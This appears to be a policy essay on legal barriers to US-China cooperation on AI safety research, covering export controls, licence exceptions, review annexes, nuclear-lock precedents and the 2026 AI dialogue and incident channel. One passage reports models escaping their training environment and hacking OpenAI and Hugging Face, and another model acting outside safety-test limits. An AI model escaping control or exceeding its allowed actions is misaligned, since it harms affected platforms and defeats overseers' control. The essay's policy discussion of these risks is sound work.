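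In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that runs on servers all over the world, and privately warned the American foundation that maintains it. The foundation prepared a fix that protected users in every country. China's industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. Chinese rules can therefore discourage the kind of report that an American exception would encourage, so the American exception would work much better if China made a matching one.

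Changing the rules can also take years. Security researchers waited four years for the international exemption and more than eight for the American one. Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so Russia could now block a similar change for AI. The United States could still write its own exception, as it did for Huawei.

### Guidance on what is already allowed

Official guidance would be quicker because it needs no change in the law. The Lawfare article calls for such guidance on biosecurity tests, but BIS could also publish worked examples for AI safety in general. One might confirm that an American group may test an open-weight model with a listed university and publish the results. Another might explain when a private warning to a foreign developer needs a licence. Universities that tell staff to avoid all research with listed partners could then check their advice against these examples.

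Experience with technical standards suggests that guidance may not be enough, because cautious lawyers seem to have wanted permission in the regulations themselves. After BIS listed Huawei, American companies were unsure whether they could still discuss standards in groups that Huawei belonged to, and some held back. BIS published an advisory opinion in August 2019, but the uncertainty continued, and in June 2020 it issued a rule that allowed the exchanges outright.

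Guidance can also be restrictive. Nobody knows for certain whether a university that runs a modified open model for a partner in Beijing is responsible for exporting the model's answers. If BIS said that it was, groups that had relied on the uncertainty might have to stop. Researchers would still be better off than if they learned the answer from an investigation, but the risk of a restrictive answer is a reason to ask narrow questions.

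### A safety annex to institutional review

A university could add a short annex to its usual review for foreign partnerships on AI safety. No detailed public proposal for such an annex seems to exist, but it would address the gap that Bucknall and colleagues describe. Applicants would state whether the work could make models more capable, who would gain most, what a partner could misuse and what would be lost if the university refused the project. Someone who knew the field but was not part of the project would check the answers.

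A 2014 US federal policy on biology research is a precedent. It required universities to review certain experiments on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for possible misuse. A committee weighed the risks and benefits and, where necessary, drew up a plan to reduce the risks. The policy applied to a short list of agents and types of experiment, so scientists could tell fairly easily whether it covered their work. AI safety has no such list, so a university would first have to decide which projects needed the annex.

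An annex would help most with projects that are legal but worry compliance staff. For example, a reviewer could approve joint work on scoring a biological test but not the exchange of reference answers. Small universities could share a panel of AI experts instead of each finding their own.

Another form could give a cautious office another reason to say no. To prevent this, a university could require the reviewer to justify a refusal as fully as an approval, and let the applicant appeal to the expert panel. The annex should not give the university a right to block publication, because such a right could make the project lose the fundamental research exclusion.

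### Would "safety" become a loophole?

Sceptics of all these reforms can point to nuclear energy. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both for peaceful purposes. India made plutonium in the reactor and exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The Indian government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion, so on its own account it had kept its promise. Canada and the United States had relied on a statement of purpose that they could not enforce after delivery.

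"Safety" is an even vaguer purpose than "peaceful". A developer could describe almost any work on making models follow instructions as safety research, and armies also want models that follow instructions. Some genuine safety work also makes models more capable. An exception for safety research could attract people who wanted to share capability research, and officials would struggle to prove that any of them had lied. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Chinese researchers have argued that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, and that people in Washington can easily read this as a demand for sensitive American technology.

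This argument is convincing against exempting everything that researchers call AI safety, but much weaker against an exemption like the one security researchers obtained in 2017. That exemption required both a good purpose and a recipient responsible for fixing the problem, and spyware systems stayed under export control whatever the seller intended. An AI exception could likewise exclude model weights, training methods and hazardous answers, and require users to keep records that BIS could inspect. Some people would still cheat, but they would gain little more than knowledge of flaws, some of which is already public.

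### Why the United States told its enemy about nuclear locks

Governments can also share safety knowledge themselves. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the armed forces to fit locks, called permissive action links, to American nuclear weapons in Europe. Without a code, a rogue officer or a thief could not set off a locked weapon. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar protection. In December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech. It is hard to tell how much the American idea influenced the later Soviet locks.

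Several things made this possible. The American government owned the secret and could disclose it without asking a company. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the benefit to the United States was obvious. The early locks were also simple, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) matters a great deal. Officials can pass on a simple idea in a conversation, but sharing a complex safety system requires specialists from both sides to work together for a long time, which takes more trust and can reveal more about the weapons. The United States shared the principle and kept the detailed designs of its warheads secret.

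The comparison with AI holds best for simple ideas. An American company that finds a good way to stop AI agents from copying themselves could announce the principle without a licence and keep its code private. The precedent is therefore a better argument for publishing than for a new exemption.

Methods for controlling AI differ from bomb locks in other respects. A method for controlling a model can also make it more useful, whereas a lock did not make a bomb more powerful. Companies own most of the relevant knowledge about AI and may want to keep it from each other as well as from China. American engineers also had a lock that worked, but no one yet has a reliable way to control a highly capable model. Researchers would have to develop one together, which requires long contact between specialists, and Ding considers such contact difficult for rivals.

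### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The main one came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed when the American administration changed.

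Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart them in Beijing in May 2026. Events that summer made the subject more urgent. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It adds that other models, including Kimi-K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, acted outside the limits of safety tests.

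In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and criminals or terrorists who use AI.

The presidents approved both plans at their Washington summit later that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical official statements. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and expected the exchange "in November". Both statements also announced a channel for reporting incidents.

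Neither government has publicly explained how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes reported in mid-November, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), that the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

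The Hugging Face case shows why these details matter, because American models attacked a platform used around the world, including by Chinese developers. After a similar attack, would the United States have to tell China within hours, or only if the models reached a Chinese network? An early warning could help China protect its systems, but it would also reveal what an unreleased American model could do. If officials have to decide this during an incident, they will probably wait too long.

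### Did the November round take place?

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue. Bessent had raised expectations on 10 November by saying that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that this was to include sharing methods for testing models. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports that on the same day Secretary of State Marco Rubio confirmed technical-level conversations but had nothing to announce.

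Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement is potentially much broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Neither report mentions a session of the dialogue or any decision about the incident channel.

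Officials may have met privately, and the conversations Rubio mentioned may be what the White House meant by an exchange "by November". The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could announce more. For now, the channel is an agreed plan that no one has shown to work.

### Experts without authority

Asia Society argues that mistrust is only part of the problem. It finds that in both countries, the officials who know how to test advanced AI models are usually not the ones with the power to make decisions about them. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap."

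On the American side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has the most expertise in testing models. Five leading companies let it examine their models, but only voluntarily, and it can't stop a release. It also has little political protection. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days. The NSA and other security agencies have much more power, but they aren't organised around testing models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has the president's confidence, but the Treasury has little experience with AI and he has only a small staff for the job.

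China's internet regulator can require security assessments before a company offers a chatbot to the public, but no Chinese agency specialises in the dangers of the most advanced models. The Foreign Ministry can negotiate but relies on outside experts. Many of those experts belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although several of its members do. Asia Society points out that one member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the Entity List, which would make its participation awkward.

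If Asia Society is right, the presidents can agree to share testing methods and still have nobody who can both explain the methods and commit a government to using them. Its main evidence is the Geneva talks, which it says lacked technical expertise and did not continue after the change of president. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says instead that the Americans sent technical experts but the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards trade and politics.

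These accounts differ on the American delegation, but both suggest that the talks lacked the right people. One lapsed channel is weak evidence for a general theory, and a new president might have ended even a well-staffed one. Still, it is sound advice that each delegation should include people who test models and people who can approve what they share.

### Do the talks help ordinary researchers?

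So far the talks have not eased any rule for the professor in California. None of the published terms mentions a licence, an Entity List entry or a grant condition. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls the same week the presidents met in Shenzhen. A week before the meeting, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had called it contradictory for the United States to promote cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

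MacCarthy and Schonander want government experts to hold regular exchanges about a short list of risks, and would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Neither side would have to make a concession in return for one from the other. Leaving both subjects out is probably the best way to keep the talks going, since either could easily end them. But it also means the officials can't agree to relax export controls for a joint safety project.

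The talks could still help indirectly. If officials agreed on which safety topics were suitable, universities and funders could cite that agreement when they approved a project. The two governments could also sponsor projects themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the nuclear tests of 1988, and arrange the licences in advance. But official projects would face some of the same obstacles, such as the Wolf Amendment's limits on the White House science office.

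Science agreements between governments do not always cover AI research. The United States and China have had a science and technology agreement since 1979. When they extended it for five years in December 2024, the American side limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. Officials could add an exception for AI safety at the next renewal or in a separate agreement.

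| Reform | Who could adopt it | What it would change for a partner on the Entity List | Would it lift a funding ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence exception | BIS, and the State Department for military items | Could allow private warnings about flaws, as with Huawei | No |
| Official guidance | BIS and the State Department | Would clarify what is already legal | No |
| Safety annex | Universities, companies and funders | Could make refusal of legal work less automatic | No |
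| Government-run projects | Both governments | Could provide licences for named projects | Only if the funding agency or Congress agreed |

The last column matters most to the professor and her partner at Fudan. They plan to publish everything, so they hardly need an export exception, but they need money that an American funder will let them spend together. NSF could exempt published AI safety research from its planned ban on listed partners. The White House could do the same in the pending grants rule, or at least let officials approve a project whose benefits clearly outweigh a small risk.
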